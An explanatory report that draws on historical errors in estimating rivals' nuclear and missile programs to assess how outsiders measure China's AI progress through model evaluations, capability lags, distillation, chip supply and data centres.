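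False alarms were common in the 1950s. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of those that could be checked were correct, but the assessments from the late 1950s were highly inaccurate. According to its *Online Appendix*, analysts in the 1950s wrongly judged that seven countries intended to build weapons.

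There is another reason forecasts may overestimate how quickly a state will get the bomb. Hymans (2012) points out in *Botching the Bomb* that nuclear programs have slowed dramatically since the mid-1960s, when most states seeking weapons were no longer in the developed world. Iraq and Libya spent vast sums over decades without getting a bomb. An analyst who expects a new program to move as fast as the American or Soviet one will therefore usually predict a bomb too early.

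Which error is more common depends on what analysts are judging. They have more often overestimated how fast a known program will advance, and more often underestimated work that a state was hiding. This is only a tendency, and the American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s were an exception because they were too low.

### A test of 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Nuclear programs are a small part of what intelligence agencies study. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested a much wider range of judgements. Fifteen Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa wrote them between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical odds to their forecasts in internal drafts, which is rare. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside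 experts then determined what had happened.

The analysts put the odds on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of the forecasts. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which accounts for how confident the analysts were. They subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from each stated probability, squared the difference, and averaged the squares. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

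Most of the analysts' remaining error came from too little confidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the stated odds more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90, brought the forecasts much closer to the outcomes. They suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same underconfidence and no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' accuracy.

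The main results leave out forecasts that were too vague to score. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical odds had ambiguous outcomes, and about a sixth of all forecasts had no odds because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might". Including either group worsened the score, but it stayed below 0.1.

These results show that intelligence analysts can forecast well, but they are weaker evidence about weapons estimates. Most of the Canadian forecasts concerned events within about a year, whereas American analysts in the 1950s had to predict the size of a secret force several years ahead, with little chance to learn from earlier results. Other officials may also be less careful than the Canadian analysts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overconfident. One possible reason for the difference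 is that managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before they were scored.

### How famous failures distort the record

Inquiries and journalists concentrate on failures, as Bollfrass notes, so the public record makes agencies look worse than they are. The Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group, claims that US intelligence has never accurately predicted when a hostile state would get nuclear weapons. Even if that is true of the exact dates, it leaves out the earlier warnings. For decades, American agencies had been saying that North Korea would be able to hit the United States with a missile at about the time it gained that ability.

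The choice of cases can also make one error look more common than it is. Iraq became the best-known recent failure because a war followed and the search afterward found nothing. A missed program enters the record only if somebody discovers it, so underestimates look rarer than they are, and no count can fully correct for this.

Some overestimates are hard to identify too. Argentina built a uranium enrichment plant in secret but never made a bomb. Some scholars think it wanted one but gave up under American pressure, while others think it never intended to build one. An analyst who warned of an Argentine bomb would have been partly right if the first group is correct and mistaken if the second is.

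### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was probably the most consequential false alarm of the twentieth century. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and scientists who had fled Europe, such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared the Nazis would be first to turn it into a weapon. Their fear helped launch the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. But in June 1942 Adolf Hitler decided against a major effort. His physicists and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

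Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. After the war, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought it would never happen. American industrialists doubted that the Soviets had the necessary precision manufacturing and skilled labour.

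Vince Houghton, a historian of nuclear intelligence, attributes the difference to how the United States organised its spying. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the wartime effort against Germany succeeded because Groves controlled it centrally, and that the later effort against the Soviet Union lacked this control. Better organisation probably helped, since American investigators did establish by late 1944 that Germany had no bomb within reach. But Groves's own prediction was much further from the truth than the agencies', so putting him in charge of estimating the Soviet program might have made the result worse.

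The American assumptions explain more. In 1939 it was prudent to assume that German scientists could build a bomb, because German physicists were among the best in the world. After 1945, Americans judged the Soviet Union's ability to build one by the quality of its ordinary industry. But the Soviet government could give the bomb priority for the country's best people and materials, and its spies had obtained details of the American design.

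### Do false fears cause "mistaken sprints"?

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against "mistaken sprints", in which a state rushes to build a new weapon because it wrongly believes that a rival is close to having it or already ahead. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and ICBMs, and that the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union, which stole its secrets. But they write that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb on the evidence available in 1942.

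Fear of Germany helped start the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't explain why the project continued. The United States kept working after its investigators had ruled out a German bomb, tested a bomb two months after Germany surrendered, and used two more against Japan. Accurate intelligence in 1942 might have made the project smaller or slower, as Belfield and Ruhl suggest. It might also have made no difference, because the United States was at war and its leaders had good reason to want such a weapon anyway.

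The missile gap supports the claim less well. The United States was already developing ICBMs when the gap appeared, and the Kennedy administration kept enlarging the force after the agencies had corrected their forecasts. Belfield and Ruhl also make the error look easier to avoid than it was. They repeat the claim of Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, but the estimate of that September gave 10 to 25 launchers. They also write that the Army and Navy dissents were sidelined, but those dissents were printed in the estimates, and their forecasts were also much too high until June 1961.

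Their examples cannot show how often false fears lead to a sprint, because in both a state did sprint. The bomber gap was an equally mistaken fear, but it led to little more than a temporary rise in B-52 production, partly because Eisenhower had the U-2 photographs.

An underestimate can also set off a sprint once events expose it. The Soviet test of 1949 shocked Washington, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. He might have done so eventually anyway, but a government that had expected the test could have taken more time to decide. Fear of a rival's program seems to make it easier for a government to start its own. The new program then gains supporters and other purposes, and correcting the estimate is rarely enough to stop it.

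Governments may also fail to act when the intelligence is right. In *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, Sokolski (2018) reviewed eight cases of states seeking nuclear weapons or rockets able to carry them, and found that the United States rarely lacked timely intelligence when it failed to act effectively. For instance, American agencies had a good understanding of Pakistan's progress toward a bomb, but officials had other priorities.

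### What pushes estimates up or down

The same influence can produce an overestimate in one case and an underestimate in another.

| Influence | Error it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Overestimate | Soviet bombers in 1956 |
| Agency budgets | Overestimate of threats that justify the agency's own weapons | The US Air Force on Soviet missiles |
| Assuming the rival thinks as you do | Either | Soviet bombers (over), Soviet biological weapons (under) |
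| Denial | Underestimate, then often overestimate after exposure | Iraq before 1991 and in 2002 |
| Boasting | Overestimate | Khrushchev on missile production |
| Correcting for the last mistake | The opposite of the last error | India in 1974 |

Worst-case planning has a sound basis. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Cold War analysts leaned toward the most dangerous plausible case because they thought an underestimate might bring defeat, while an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. If ignoring a real threat would do ten times as much harm as preparing for a false one, a government should prepare once the threat's probability exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

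That is a reason to prepare for the threat, but not to report it as likely. If analysts quietly add a safety margin, policymakers who don't know about it may add another. The margins also multiply. If an analyst overstates the number of a rival's factories, the output of each factory, and the share of weapons sent to combat units by 50% each, the forecast will be more than three times the true number of weapons.

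Worst-case planning also doesn't protect against threats that nobody takes seriously. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1954), the agencies admitted to having "very little information" on new Soviet bombers, but still projected about 500 turboprop heavy bombers by the end of 1957, assuming that a factory had started producing them in April 1953. By mid-1957 the Soviets had about 40. The agencies also wrote that the Soviet Union could make biological weapons but that there was "no evidence at present" that it was developing them, although it had been working on them since 1928. They had little evidence in either case, but they assumed rapid production of bombers and treated the lack of evidence on biological weapons as a reason to lower their estimate.

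Budget interests can lower estimates as well as raise them. The Air Force wanted more missiles, so it benefited from high estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Army competed with the Air Force for money and had less reason to exaggerate. After Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, few officials had budgets that depended on the Soviet program.

Analysts who assume that a rival thinks as they do can likewise err in either direction. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American agencies put the odds at better than even that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970, but India's arsenal took roughly two decades longer. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that agencies habitually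 exaggerated nuclear programs only when they expected an arms race. The United States made the opposite mistake over Cuba in 1962. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis 2010) recounts Sherman Kent's explanation that his office missed the Soviet decision to send missiles because it could not believe Khrushchev would make such a blunder.

A state's denials make rivals more likely to underestimate its weapons program, as long as the denials are believed. Once a state is caught lying, analysts tend to distrust even its true statements, as they did with Iraq. Boasting usually leads to overestimates, but analysts can discount it too heavily. Pakistan and North Korea made little secret of wanting nuclear weapons, and the United States still underestimated both.

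Correcting for the last mistake is the hardest influence to judge, because agencies ought to learn from their failures. American intelligence gave no warning of India's first nuclear test in May 1974. That October it judged that India would more likely than not build nuclear weapons and might already have begun, overestimating how fast India would move. Psychologists call this pattern "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish an agency for missing a program, so it accepts more false alarms until they punish it for those. Lowering the standard of proof reduces missed programs but increases false alarms, whereas better evidence can reduce both. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* attributes the improvement of the 1960s to learning from earlier failures, so overcorrection is not inevitable.

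### What should a failed search change?

Many of these arguments come down to how much an analyst should conclude from finding nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a program exists, judged before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it did. A search can come up empty because the program exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or because there is no program, which has probability 1 − *p*. After an empty search, the probability that the program exists is therefore

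*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

This assumes that searchers never report a program that isn't there. If the odds that a program exists are even at the start, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability from 0.50 to only 0.44 if it had a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real program, and to 0.09 if it had a 90 per cent chance.

| Probability before the search | After an empty search, *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
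|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

An analyst who starts out 90 per cent sure that a rival has a weapons program can reasonably remain undecided after a thorough search finds nothing. That partly excuses those who still suspected Iraq in early 2003. But an empty search can never raise the probability of a program, and it leaves the probability unchanged only if the search had no chance of finding one.

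Analysts can only guess at *d* when a rival hides its programs. They can work out how often they detected the programs they know about, but they can't count the ones they never found. According to Sokolski, agencies missed the early construction of a reactor in Syria and South Africa's 1977 preparation of a nuclear test site. Both were discovered later, but others may never have been. In 2014 a Pentagon study, *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies*, concluded that US agencies were poorly equipped to detect new nuclear programs (Sanger and Broad 2014, *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*). It warned that the spread of nuclear power gave states more opportunities to hide small programs.

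The rival also works to lower *d*, sometimes without the searchers knowing. Argentina began its enrichment plant in 1978, and at first only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. A former Argentine official later said an American nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and his hosts camouflaged everything and gave him a false tour. The official may have embellished the story, and the CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981. If the story is true, a visit that should have been very likely to expose the plant had almost no chance of doing so.

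Suppose analysts think it equally likely that a rival hides well, so that *d* is 0.2, or badly, so that *d* is 0.9. If they start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a program exists, a search that finds nothing should lower that chance to 31 per cent. It should also make them about 89 per cent sure that the program, if it exists, is well hidden. When searches failed to find Iraq's mobile plants, the CIA concluded that the plants were well hidden but did not become less confident that they existed.

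Repeating the search helps less than it seems to. If ten searches are independent and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding the program, the chance that at least one finds it is about 89 per cent. But ten satellite passes over a basement laboratory will all fail for the same reason, so they should count as little more than one search.

*d* also depends on the size of the program. A failed search can rule out a big program but reveal little about a small one, as the Army and Navy recognised in 1961, so analysts should give separate odds for each. Inspectors can raise the odds of detecting even small programs. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence, even when inspectors checked only the sites a state had declared, because their presence made secret work much harder to hide.

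## What can outsiders measure of a rival's AI progress?

Chinese companies publish many of their best AI models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American and British testers can therefore examine these models on their own computers, which gives them far more access than analysts in the 1950s had to Soviet bombers. Testers usually express the result as a capability lag, which is how many months one group's best models trail another's on a stated measure. Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models about four to eight months behind the most capable American ones, known as frontier models.

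Outsiders know much less about the models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, the computing power they have, and any secret government work.

### How the US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

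CAISI gave the model nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

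CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulties of the tasks they were given by finding the values that best fitted the models' results on 16 benchmarks, with each subject weighted equally. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

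DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On one set of published mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to a published test, and the answers may also end up in its training data.

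CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make its figure more credible than DeepSeek's.

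### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a shorter lag when it compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. From January to late May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as matching an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

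This rule favors the open models. When Epoch required an open model's best estimate to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

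The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

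On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 was five months behind. AISI also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that range, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model released just under seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 did worse. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. The testers also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a hacking skill or has failed to keep a long plan going.

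### Turning a score into months

Suppose companies in Sudland release their best models on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, with scores of 100, 110 and 120. On 1 October a company in Norland releases a model that scores 112. Three testers could turn that score into three different lags:

- One matches the Norland model to the May model, the latest one it beats, and reports a lag of five months.
- Another draws a straight line between Sudland's scores, finds that it crossed 112 around 25 May, and reports a little over four months.
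- A third asks when a Sudland model first scored at least 112. The answer is 1 September, so the lag is one month.

Their results differ because outsiders see progress only when a company releases a model, not because any of them made a mistake. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, also points out this problem. If Sudland's companies released a slightly better model every week, the three methods would nearly agree.

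All three lags measure how long ago the leader had the ability its rival has now. They do not show Sudland how long Norland will need to reach 120, which would be four months at two points a month or eight months at one. That remaining time is more useful to a government planning its next move, but estimating it requires a forecast of the rival's progress.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage like this means little unless the reader knows how hard the tests are. For example, DeepSeek V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics problems but 34 points behind on PortBench.

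### One model, five lags

Assessments of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, show how much a model's measured progress depends on the test. The American testers at CAISI reported separate results for overall ability and cybersecurity in their July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index from the company Artificial Analysis and measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score.

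| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

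Every tester examined the same model, but the longest lag they found is twice the shortest. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Private tests generally show longer lags than public ones. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The same analysis warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it still needed a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per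 cent lower.

The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is not the same as comparing China with the United States, because the American companies Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models and China's Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. When Epoch AI compared the two countries, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

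These comparisons also use release dates, which can be months after a company finishes training a model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author would add about two months to the American lead for this reason. That figure is a personal estimate, but the lead is probably longer than release dates suggest. If an American company holds a model for four months before release and a Chinese company holds an equally good one for one month, a five-month gap between the releases means an eight-month gap between the finished models.

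### Later results in 2026

In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for about 20.

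The institutes did not give a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark, so it was less certain than their scores for other models.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the overall lag might grow to nine months. At that time, the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and the nine-month figure was partly a guess about the effect of new American restrictions. Epoch's estimate is firmer, but it covers only cyber capabilities.

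### Models trained on a rival's answers

A rival's test scores may also reflect other developers' work. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, companies across the industry use distillation for many purposes, and in early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

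If the accusations are right, a lag of six months shows how far behind Chinese companies are when they can learn from American models, but not how far behind they would be otherwise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate the lag without that help. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculated that leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI (compute) as Chinese labs. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months.

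IFP's 6.5-month figure rests on thin evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published. Chinese companies also benefit from American work in ways other than distillation, since they can hire researchers, read papers, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American labs have used it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Such gains are hard to separate from those of distillation.

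Some people who build models think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly gives a model its start, and that the large gains come from later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. On this view, a Chinese lab that lost access to American models would still need another way to start but could do the most important training itself.

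The number of questions that Chinese companies have put to American models does not show how much the companies' progress depends on copying. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 16 million such exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the reported campaigns as very mixed, and notes that outsiders cannot tell how much other use went unnoticed. Anthropic also competes with these companies, which gives it a reason to attribute their success to copying.

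Distillation may make a model look better on tests than it is in use. An April 2026 White House memorandum claimed that distilled models only appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1. Later results for Kimi K3 fit the White House's claim better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest tasks. American companies block many dangerous cyber requests, so a model distilled from theirs would have fewer good answers to learn from.

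New defences against distillation could provide a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect systematic copying, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by half a year, the lag should now grow noticeably. But the United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, so if the lag does grow, analysts will have trouble telling which measure was responsible.

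### Counting chips

Analysts watch compute more closely than any other input because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. China's supply consists of chips it makes, imports legally, smuggles in or rents abroad. Analysts need different evidence to estimate each of these.

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production depend heavily on yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Suppose a factory processes 5,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 AI chips on each. At a yield of 20 per cent it makes 60,000 working chips a month, and at 50 per cent it makes 150,000. Analysts could know the exact number of wafers and still be wrong about output by a factor of two and a half. American analysts in the 1950s could similarly find a Soviet aircraft plant and misjudge how much it produced.

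Estimates of Huawei's chip output also depend on where its wafers come from. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says the Chinese company can make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, an American chip widely used for AI. But Huawei's best chips relied on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and American sanctions were making those wafers harder to get. SMIC, the main Chinese alternative, had lower yields and worse performance, and the project expected China to need years to catch up. An estimate that assumes Huawei's stock of foreign wafers is nearly gone will be far lower than one that assumes smuggling continues.

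Even an accurate count of chips would not show how much useful work they can do together. During training, chips constantly exchange data, and slow connections leave them idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the connections in Huawei's newer system had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, though the gap was narrowing.

The 16-to-1 figure combines many such judgements, so it is much less certain than a single number makes it look. IFP's figure compares the leading labs and includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole, which is a different claim.

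People who cite these figures often have an interest in how large the American lead appears. The presenter for 80,000 Hours favours slowing AI down if safety requires it, and a large lead makes that look less risky. Anthropic describes the American lead in compute as substantial and supports export controls, which protect the company from Chinese competitors. Both may be right that the lead is large, and the weaknesses of Chinese chips support that view, but neither is a neutral source for the lead's exact size.

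### Data centres, electricity and staff

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power connections. Suppose Sudland's analysts photograph a new site in Norland and work out that it can draw 100 megawatts. The site can power about 67,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, or 50,000 if each needs 2 kilowatts.

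The photographs give the analysts a useful upper limit on the site's computing power, but they don't show whether the halls are full. If Norland's chips are a third as fast as Sudland's, the site has a third of the computing power it would have with the same number of Sudland's chips, yet it looks the same from above. The analysts also cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and they will miss any chips that Norland's companies rent in other countries.

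National electricity figures are a much poorer guide. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, disagrees with people who take this as a sign that China will win in AI. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips.

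Outsiders can easily find staff numbers, but interpreting them is hard. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours says that more of them are staying there to work. In a study Qian cites, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Both claims can be true because the study covers only people who were already working in America. Outsiders can't infer much about the quality of a country's models from either claim. Nor can they assume that model quality is proportional to a company's staff numbers, such as DeepSeek's, which were about a twentieth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025.

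### What stays hidden

Outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Chinese companies usually have good reason to release models quickly, because they want customers and attention, so their best released model is probably close to the best they have. If the government told them to keep their strongest models secret, Chinese progress could appear to stall even if it was speeding up.

A rival could make a model harder to test just by keeping it closed. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can see testers' questions and could learn from them. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and they ran only a selected set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

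New training methods are even harder to detect, since they may exist only in a few researchers' heads and some computer code. OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, works through a problem at length before answering. It showed other companies that this approach worked, and several adopted it, but outsiders could not have found the method by counting OpenAI's chips. If a Chinese lab made a similar discovery, estimates based on compute would overstate its lag until it released a model.

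A secret government project could use the same chips, buildings and engineers as a commercial chatbot. Analysts might look for indirect signs of such a project, such as companies losing access to chips that the state had taken. But these signs have innocent explanations. In late 2026 Z.ai reportedly postponed new models because American restrictions had cut its access to advanced chips. A secret government order to hand over its chips could have caused the same delay.

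### Launchers or laboratories?

Outsiders can see some parts of a rival's AI program, as satellites photographed Soviet missile launchers in 1961, but other parts are easier to hide, as Biopreparat hid Soviet weapons laboratories behind civilian work.

| What analysts want to know | Best outside evidence | Closest weapons case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of a released model | Direct tests | None; analysts seldom had a rival's newest weapon to test |
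| Size of large data centres | Satellite images, power connections | Soviet missile launchers |
| Output of chip factories | Equipment, wafer supply, estimated yield | Soviet bomber production |
| Purpose of a data centre | People who work there | Soviet vaccine plants |
| Unreleased models and new methods | Insiders, leaks | Soviet biological weapons research |

False alarms about released AI models are easier to correct than the bomber gap was, because outsiders can test the models directly. Observers in 1955 had to guess the number of Soviet Bison bombers from a flypast, but anyone who doubts a Chinese company's claims about an open-weight model can download it and check.

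Analysts get less warning of an AI model's deployment than of a missile's. The Soviet Union needed years to build a missile force after it had tested a missile, and satellites could photograph the launch sites under construction. A developer that has finished training a model can copy it onto thousands of chips almost at once, so the model may already be in wide use by the time outsiders learn that it exists.

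An AI project needs its chips and power in place before it starts, so outsiders can search for them, but the search is most useful against large projects. A secret Chinese project as large as the biggest American ones would need huge data centres and a large part of China's advanced chips, and a careful search would probably find some trace of it. But a project that needed only a few thousand chips could run inside an ordinary commercial data centre, and satellite images would reveal almost nothing about it.

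## Has China's AI progress been misjudged, and what did governments do about it?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best. OpenAI had already told officials that its lead was only a few months, and R1 fitted that estimate. The release still shocked many American investors and officials, which suggests that they had underestimated China. Much of the shock came from how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent.

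American officials have since used competition with China to argue for light regulation and for both tighter and looser controls on chip exports. Some of these policies depended on a judgement about Chinese progress, but others had different causes, including one that the Trump administration adopted on the day R1 came out.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, published a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well on standard tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though slightly worse than Claude on software engineering. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, built from V3. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that o1 had appeared only four months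 earlier.

According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior officials, including National Security Council members, that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. If OpenAI counted Chinese companies as competitors, this was a good estimate.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time it used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and so estimated the training cost at $5.576 million. The company said this estimate left out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out researchers' salaries, because it counts only chip rental.

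In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of that number. People who contrasted the $5.6 million cost of training V3 with the billions that American companies were spending were therefore comparing one training run with the budgets of whole companies.

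The figure is plausible for what it covers. Developers often estimate the computation needed for training as six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

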